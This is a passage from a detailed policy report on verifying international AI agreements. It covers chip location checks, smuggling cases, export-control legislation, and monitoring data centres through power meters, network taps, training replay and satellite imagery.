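Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai and leaves a computer in Singapore to intercept the challenge. That computer doesn't have the key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, and the extra delay reveals the distance.

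The test's usefulness depends on local geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore easily rules out Hainan. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out China. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the circle around each one.

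Cables take detours and routers hold data in queues, so a chip usually appears farther away than it is. To reduce this error, the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Signing the reply also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. A cheat could also use a private radio link, since radio signals travel through air about 50 per cent faster than light travels through fibre. A verifier worried about this should treat a 10 ms reply as a limit of 1,500 km.

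*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses whether location verification is a viable way to enforce export controls and worth its cost. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

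The method should be cheap, and O'Gara and colleagues expect chip owners to be able to prove possession at low cost. Chips that already have a signing key need only new software, so the main equipment is the network of landmark servers. Renting 200 servers around the world at $500 a month each would cost a verifier $1.2 million a year, about the price of 40 H100s at $30,000 each. Staff to follow up failed checks would probably cost more than the servers.

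### What a location check cannot show

A chip that is disconnected from the internet sends no reply, and there are many innocent reasons for this. It may be broken, in storage, or in a data centre that the owner keeps offline for security. The verifier then knows only where the chip was when it last replied. A few missing replies mean little, but several thousand chips at one site going offline in the same week would be a good reason to send an inspector. Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working unless they regularly proved their location, which is much more contentious.

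The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to sign replies while the chip ran in Shanghai. Extracting a key would take skill and laboratory equipment, and perhaps a separate effort for every chip, so the difficulty would deter smugglers more than it would a government.

Even a correct location doesn't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location test. Much of this renting was legal until November 2026.

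### The evidence on smuggling

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 of them could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks, while 10,000 would take most of a year. The figure for 2026 could be well outside that range.

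Court cases give a firmer minimum for smuggling, though they cover only smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, some relabelled with a made-up brand name.

In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed in Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the whole sum was spent on eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each, it would have bought between 50,000 and 67,000 chips. Prosecutors also allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find, with serial-number labels taken from the real ones. If that is true, checking labels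 did more harm than good, because it gave inspectors false confidence. Requiring a signed reply from each chip would have exposed the dummies at once.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reversed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

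Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under US investigation for possible diversion of chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, uses New York Times reporting to explain how the company got its chips. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship the chips because the buyer was nominally Singaporean.

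Huang told senators that Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June 2025. McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the committee that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

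A registry would have helped here because it would have recorded resales to Megaspeed after June 2025 as transfers. Location checks would have helped less. They could have exposed any chips that went on to China, but not any that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Alibaba from there.

McGuire considered the most important purpose of the hearings to be establishing how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, but Huang did not provide a number. So after four years of export controls, neither the government nor the public has a reliable count. An IAEA inspector would call this a failure of completeness, because Nvidia can count the chips it sold but cannot trace what its customers' customers did with them.

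### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The draft allows for facility inspections, statements from the company or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law's value would depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department required, because they differ greatly in strength. Megaspeed could have signed a statement, and the dummy servers were allegedly built to pass an inspection.

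The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on the day of Huang's testimony. Leaders had not yet released the text of the package, so its tracking requirements could change. McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year.

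The chip industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

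Nvidia's own product has since weakened the objection further. In December 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips, and stressed that its use was optional and that Nvidia's chips contained no tracking hardware. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

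That is a real but limited change of policy. The software covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The company gave no start date for the requirement, which applies only to neoclouds and does not cover Chinese affiliates inside the United States. Nvidia also runs the scheme itself, although it loses sales if it detects too much smuggling. Huang conceded in a written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia says it will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

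Opponents of the Act also fear that tracking will reduce American companies' exports. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a June 2026 letter that reliable verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would profit from it. O'Gara and colleagues, who do not sell such technology, also think that reliable location reports could spare third countries from wider controls. That argument has become stronger since 16 November 2026, when the US government began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A company that could prove where its chips were would have a better case for a licence.

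The security objection is stronger. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building "kill switches" and hidden access into chips would be a gift to hackers. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against location checks, which don't need the ability to stop a chip or read its data. Any added software can have flaws, but a location check could use a small program that only signs random numbers, and independent experts could examine it.

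China's internet regulator made a related complaint in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for legal sale in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Beijing's distrust is a limited problem for the Chip Security Act, because the act's main purpose is to find chips that should not be in China at all.

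An international agreement would require China to accept the same checks on its own data centres. Chinese officials would have to trust security hardware and software designed by an American company, and the company's promise would not be enough. They would probably want to inspect the code, operate some of the landmarks themselves, and run the same tests on chips in the United States.

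## Checking what declared data centres compute

Once inspectors know where AI chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because enrichment changes the material itself. An inspector can hold a gamma-ray detector against a steel cylinder of uranium and estimate within minutes what fraction of the uranium is uranium-235. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month is physically the same as one that answered customers' questions, and the operator can copy the trained model elsewhere and delete the original. Data centre inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the chips are running, or require records that an operator could not easily invent afterwards.

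*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, divides the inspectors' task into four subgoals. They must confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever subgoal inspectors check least well, so strong evidence on three does not make up for weak evidence on the fourth. Finding hidden data centres requires separate search methods, but the other three subgoals concern sites that inspectors can enter.

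Suppose a company declares that 20,000 of its chips spent three months training a model while another 30,000 served customers. Inspectors would want to know whether the training happened as described, whether the data included anything forbidden, and whether the other 30,000 chips really served customers. They could learn a little of this without entering the building.

### What cloud providers already see

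Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so they keep detailed records for billing. Ansari lists the type of chip, the chip-hours used, the network layout, the power draw and the network traffic, and rates this information as usable today. A regulator could also ask providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to find out who controls each customer's company and why the customer wants the chips. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

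Providers can look for large training runs without reading anyone's code or data. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total passes some fraction of a legal threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, so a provider might ask questions at 3.5 million. A customer could avoid this by splitting the run evenly among four providers, each of which would see only about 1.7 million hours. The providers would have to pool their records to notice the full run. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to report it.

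Chip-hours don't show what kind of work a customer is doing. To estimate that, a provider can use a workload classifier, a program that guesses the type of job from signs such as power draw and memory traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites a classifier that distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but warns that the result may not hold for frontier models in commercial data centres. The users tested also had no reason to disguise their work. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against users who did.

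Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard measurements, including temperature, power and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then improved a classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The final classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. They also tested it on each family after leaving that family out of its training examples, since a real cheat would try something new. Average accuracy fell to about 92 per cent, and on the hardest disguises it ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

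The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of permitted jobs. In a data centre that ran 10,000 permitted jobs and ten secret training runs, inspectors would have to pick out the ten from more than 300 alarms. That is still far fewer than 10,000 jobs to investigate, so a classifier could help inspectors decide where to look.

A more serious problem is that the measurements come from software on the machine itself, which the operator can change. A cloud company can trust them when it monitors a tenant who cannot change that software, but an inspector who suspects the company itself cannot rely on them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that, for such an inspection, their method would need hardware that prevents the operator from forging the readings.

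### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors can also ask the operator to prove that it did what it declared. The result of each training step depends only on the weights before it, the data, the settings and some random numbers, so anyone who has all of these can repeat the step. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed using this as evidence in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind language model, turned the idea into an inspection scheme:

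1. During training, software on each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.
2. The operator saves complete snapshots of the weights at intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers that led from one snapshot to the next.
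3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the operator has to match each hash to a declared training run.
4. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, load the earlier snapshot onto a cluster they trust, and repeat the training up to the next snapshot.
5. If the result matches the operator's snapshot, they accept that interval. If not, they ask for an explanation.

The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which intervals the inspector will choose, as with random checks of a chip inventory. If it has faked 100 of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeats 30 has a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake. Repeating 3 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 100 H100s 90 days, so the trusted cluster could be fairly small. If the operator had faked only ten intervals, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 for a similar chance.

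Snapshots are also a burden to store. A full snapshot of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, including the extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight, takes up nearly five terabytes, so a thousand would take up nearly five petabytes.

The main technical difficulty is that repeating a training computation, even honestly, rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. A computer that kept three significant figures and added 4 and 4 to 1,000 would get 1,010 if it added the two 4s first. If it started with the 1,000, it would get 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down after each addition. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order varies between types of chip. The small differences build up over many steps. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, and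 a cheat may be able to hide something within the margin they allow.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets that margin by experiment. The system lets customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model check that it did the job properly. Before the job begins, someone runs a little of the same training honestly on several types of chip and measures how far the results differ. The comparison uses gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight, because later stages of an update can mask a discrepancy in the weights themselves. After the job, a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the margin.

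OVIG caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, including skipped data, lower-precision arithmetic and an attack built to stay inside the margin while changing the model's behaviour. It required 14.3 per cent more computation. Keeping a snapshot every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage almost 2,000-fold on one model without letting an attack through.

OVIG also rejected some honest work. It wrongly rejected an average of 0.055 per cent of intervals when the researchers reused a margin under different conditions, but the rate reached 1.1 per cent when they changed the training data. At 1.1 per cent, if errors were independent, an inspector who checked 30 intervals per run would reject at least one interval in 28 per cent of honest runs. A treaty body would do better to treat a rejection as grounds for a second repetition than as proof of cheating. OVIG also relies on AI companies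 publishing the initial model and the training data, which they would refuse to do for their best models.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to help scientists trust each other's results. It adds a signed entry to a log at each training step. Storing all the weights each time would take too long, so the software combines them into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. Each entry links to the previous one, which makes later changes to the log easy to detect. The software also repeats a random 1 per cent of steps as a check.

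Training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected extra, missing or substituted data when there was enough of it to affect the model meaningfully. Detecting extra data would matter for an agreement that banned, for example, training on certain biological sequences. An older statistical test by Choi and colleagues can find signs that a model has learned from the declared data, but cannot reliably show that it learned from nothing else.

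Liu and Sharma assume, however, that the trainer cannot alter the part of their software that signs the log. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but less so for a government with good engineers. Their experiments also only covered models of up to 2 billion parameters, and OVIG's language model had 4 billion, about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could in principle show that the training was correct without revealing the model or repeating any steps, but Liu and Sharma consider existing versions too slow to be practical.

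Even a perfect repetition of the declared work shows only that the operator did that work, and cannot rule out other work on the same chips. To check for other work, inspectors need to know roughly how busy the chips were.

### Power meters and network taps

An inspector can measure a chip's electricity supply without trusting any software on the chip. Training uses power in a regular cycle because the chips in a large cluster calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results. Chips that answer users' questions handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use has no such cycle.

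Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, the use of trained models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also disguised the training in four ways. When the classifier had not seen the disguise before, it still detected the training at least 99 per cent of the time for three disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent of the time for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

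Those tests required examples of cheating to train the classifier. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 hidden periods of training that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Again, the experiment used only one chip, with a small model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, but the experiment could not test how well that would work with only one chip.

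The method also depends on the original recording covering all permitted work and no forbidden work. Inspectors soon notice if they have left out a type of permitted work, because the monitor sounds an alarm whenever that work runs. But if the operator gets forbidden work into the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag that work, with no sign of a fault. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who studied it and adapted to it.

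A sensor on every chip would be expensive, so researchers have also looked at metering the power used by an entire building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this only on simulated power readings. A meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of runs. In small training experiments, the same disguise raised the computing needed to reach a given result by between 93 and 267 per cent. The meter detects regular cycles in power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also cause false alarms.

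Measuring how much computation a data centre did is harder than recognising training, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the work and with settings the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100s that, in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full normal capacity. With further restrictions and the ability to repeat the declared work, inspectors could reduce that to about 6 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same fraction would equal the capacity of 6,000 chips, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in about seven weeks. Power meters would therefore be of little use for enforcing a low compute threshold at a site that large.

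Network taps monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a design for a gateway through which all this traffic would pass. An operator might still train a secret model inside, but would have trouble getting the weights out or letting outsiders use it.

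The gateway would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic. It would hash the contents of each message and replace details that could carry a hidden signal, such as timing and certain address fields. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Staff there could run the declared model on the same questions and check whether it gave the same answers.

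The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Storage does grow with traffic. Chatbots often send each word or word fragment in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a service that sent a trillion such messages a day would have to store 200 terabytes of packaging daily.

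The design's main advantage for rival governments is that they would not have to agree on a trusted chip, which might contain a hidden flaw. Simple optical splitters would send both sides a copy of the light carrying the hashes. The operator could confirm that the inspectors received nothing else. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers, so neither could control them.

Cankaya and colleagues present a specification but no test results from a working device. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Their design assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from adding another cable or carrying a hard drive out. Taps between the chips could give inspectors direct evidence of the computation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the strongest versions would require new networking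 hardware, because manufacturers package some networking hardware together with the chips.

### Certificates signed by the chips

The chips could provide the most detailed evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which a processor can run a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The processor can sign an attestation that identifies the program it ran. In an inspection, both sides would first examine the test program. The company would then supply its encrypted model and the inspector would supply encrypted test questions, which only the approved program could decrypt. The inspector would get a signed result without seeing the model, and the company could not tailor the model to the questions.

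The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes going further, with chips that sign certificates for all their work. One certificate might state that a particular model came from particular code and data, and another that the model produced a particular answer. The chip's start-up software would have to stop the operator from switching the certificates off.

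A training run on thousands of chips is harder to certify than a job on one. Each chip can sign only for its own part of the computation, so for Llama 3.1 405B inspectors would have needed consistent signed statements from 16,384 H100s, as well as evidence that nobody had altered the data the chips exchanged at every step. The fast links between H100s are unencrypted. Nvidia's later chips encrypt the links within a server, and its newest system protects a whole rack of 72 chips, but a run on 16,384 chips would still need more than 200 of these racks.

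Security is the greater worry, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections in leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these protections. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software but usually not those in the hardware, so fixing a serious flaw could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. As with location checks, China's distrust of American chips would be an obstacle, and American inspectors may soon have the same problem with Chinese chips. The same protected hardware could also be used to block unapproved work, which raises separate questions about who would control it.

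### Combining six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose addressing these weaknesses with several methods that fail for different reasons. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals if governments developed it fully.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of code, data and results | Flawed chips and untrusted suppliers |
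| Network taps | Data that the chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with repeated samples of the declared work | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
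| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Half of the layers depend on people, and large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Whistleblowers can also strengthen the technical layers, since an operator who wants to tamper with thousands of chips will probably need help. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

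*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible answer to every problem it identifies in the six layers. But according to the paper, determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. The 2026 experiments have improved the evidence for sensors and repeated training, but most used single chips, small models or simulations. If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to rely mainly on people rather than on the technical layers.

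### Putting inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay by Choussat and Khoja published in AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, takes that conclusion much further. It appeared eight days after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The essay argues that the United States and China could each let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies, which it calls whole-lab inspection, without waiting for secure chips or new sensors.

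Inspectors would work beside the staff, question them and enter the data centres. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Much of this would be easy to arrange, because companies already collect the information to manage their computers and protect themselves. AI systems could search it for suspicious activity and pass the results to the inspectors.

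This would let inspectors enforce rules that they couldn't check by measuring power use. If an agreement banned AI systems from designing more capable successors on their own, inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power, read the code and ask the researchers what each job was for. They could also check whether the data used in the later stages of training was meant to make a model safer or to improve its general abilities.

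One objection is that the companies would be exposing their most valuable secrets to a rival country. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss discoveries on internal message boards. Governments can bribe or coerce staff and break into networks. On this view, official access would change little, and a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

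This seems too optimistic. Theft may fail, and a spy may get part of a method without learning why it works or which alternatives failed. An inspector with access to the code, the discussions and the people would legally get a much fuller explanation every day. The country with the better technology would also give away more than it received. Inspectors might also see customers' private data or military work. A government frightened enough of AI might accept these drawbacks, as the essay predicts, but they would be considerable.

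Whole-lab inspection is also vulnerable to deception. The company's own systems produce the logs, so a company with its government's help could leave things out of them. Like a state trying to deceive the IAEA, it would then have to keep all the other evidence consistent with the logs, which would be difficult in a large project. Moving a small team to a secret site might work better. To guard against that, the essay proposes auditing chip manufacturers and tracking their sales.

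AI Frontiers cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads. Their work was closer to counting chips than to reading a company's code, because they did not learn how the warheads worked. Under New START, the last treaty of this kind, the host could cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors counted them.

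### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

Inspectors need to measure a sealed container to confirm that it holds part of a warhead, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier, in which a detector and a computer sit inside a closed box. The computer checks, for example, whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The inspectors see only a green or red light.

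Both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it might secretly store the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host might have rigged it to show green. One precaution is to build several identical boxes and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Although the problem was narrow, the project spent six years on it and ended before either country had used such a system in real inspections.

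The IAEA has more practical experience of protecting commercial secrets at enrichment plants, whose owners do not want outsiders to study their centrifuges. Under an approach that governments and inspectors agreed in 1983, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. They follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipework that could allow the plant to make highly enriched uranium. They can spot these changes without knowing how the centrifuges work.

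Several AI proposals follow the same principle. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would give inspectors hashes instead of messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes secure clusters in which inspectors would control the machines while the company controlled everything that left the building. The company's model and data could be loaded into these clusters, and perhaps only a "pass" or "fail" result would leave the building.

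Checks on declared data centres work best when a rule has a simple test, such as whether a run stayed below a compute threshold or whether a data centre did any training at all. It is much harder to build a device that detects whether a project is meant to make AI more capable, because the answer may depend on a researcher's intentions or on how the company plans to use the result. Governments that want rules on such projects would have to let inspectors see more, or let an AI system read the records inside a secure cluster and report only its conclusions. For the second option, they would have to agree on an AI system that both sides trusted, which may be harder than agreeing on a plutonium detector.

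## Finding undeclared data centres and dispersed training

Power meters, network taps and repeated training all require inspectors to know which building to enter. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how little they could discover by visiting only the buildings a state had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared uranium in order. But its inspectors had routine access only to agreed points in the declared buildings, and Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb in some of the site's other buildings.

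After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned them, so few analysts expected anyone to build more. Dust from Tuwaitha also contained uranium that could not have come from any of Iraq's declared work, and dust sampling became one of the main reforms that followed.

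### Traces of enrichment

Most enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas. Small amounts leak, react with moisture in the air and settle as particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths and send the cloths to specialised laboratories, where technicians measure the proportion of uranium-235 in individual particles. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, and fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 per cent. A single particle at 60 per cent from a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel is enough to require an explanation.

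The particles are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found enriched uranium. Iran said it came from imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and later analysis largely supported this for the most highly enriched particles. The particles therefore revealed secret centrifuge work, but they could have misled inspectors about how far Iran had got with enrichment.

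Computation leaves no such trace, so an inspector looking for an undeclared data centre would have to find it while the chips are still there. The inspector would have to rely on the site's appearance, its power supply, the purchase of its chips or the people who work there.

### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a data centre each search method could find. They allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100, so the 3,200 chips that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 3.2 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment might raise that to 4 or 5 MW, similar to a large hospital. A big aluminium smelter draws around 800 MW, so in less than nine hours it would use as much electricity as the chips would over the whole run, about 6,900 megawatt-hours.

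The most visible part of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes using satellite pictures of chillers, together with building permits and hardware specifications, to estimate a site's capacity. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, yet it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Among American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, only 3 per cent have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. The clue disappears at smaller sizes:

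| H100s | Power | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Typical cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | Ordinary air conditioning | Mid-sized shops and offices |

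Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 MW, the same size as the worked example. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit is based on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

If the limit is roughly right, satellites can detect training runs much better at some compute thresholds than at others. A 90-day run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32 MW and should be visible. A 90-day run at the EU's threshold would probably not be visible, and one at the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban would draw only about as much power as a large supermarket.

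Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI deliberately concentrated on the largest sites, and those it has located hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

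Heat can show whether a building is in operation. The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images, taken by day and night, that show details 3.5 metres across, and says that a future satellite group could photograph a place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. A 10 MW data centre on 2,000 square metres would fill about 160 pixels of such an image and give off about five times as much heat as the midday sun delivers to its roof. Other industrial buildings, such as foundries, are also hot, so thermal images are probably most useful for watching sites of 10 MW or more that analysts have already noticed, such as to see when a new one starts operating.

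### Electricity, chips and money

Electricity companies could search their records for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, while a data centre's use barely changes. A threshold of 10 MW would leave a fairly short list. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres that large, though they probably missed some, especially in China. An inspector would also have to rule out factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

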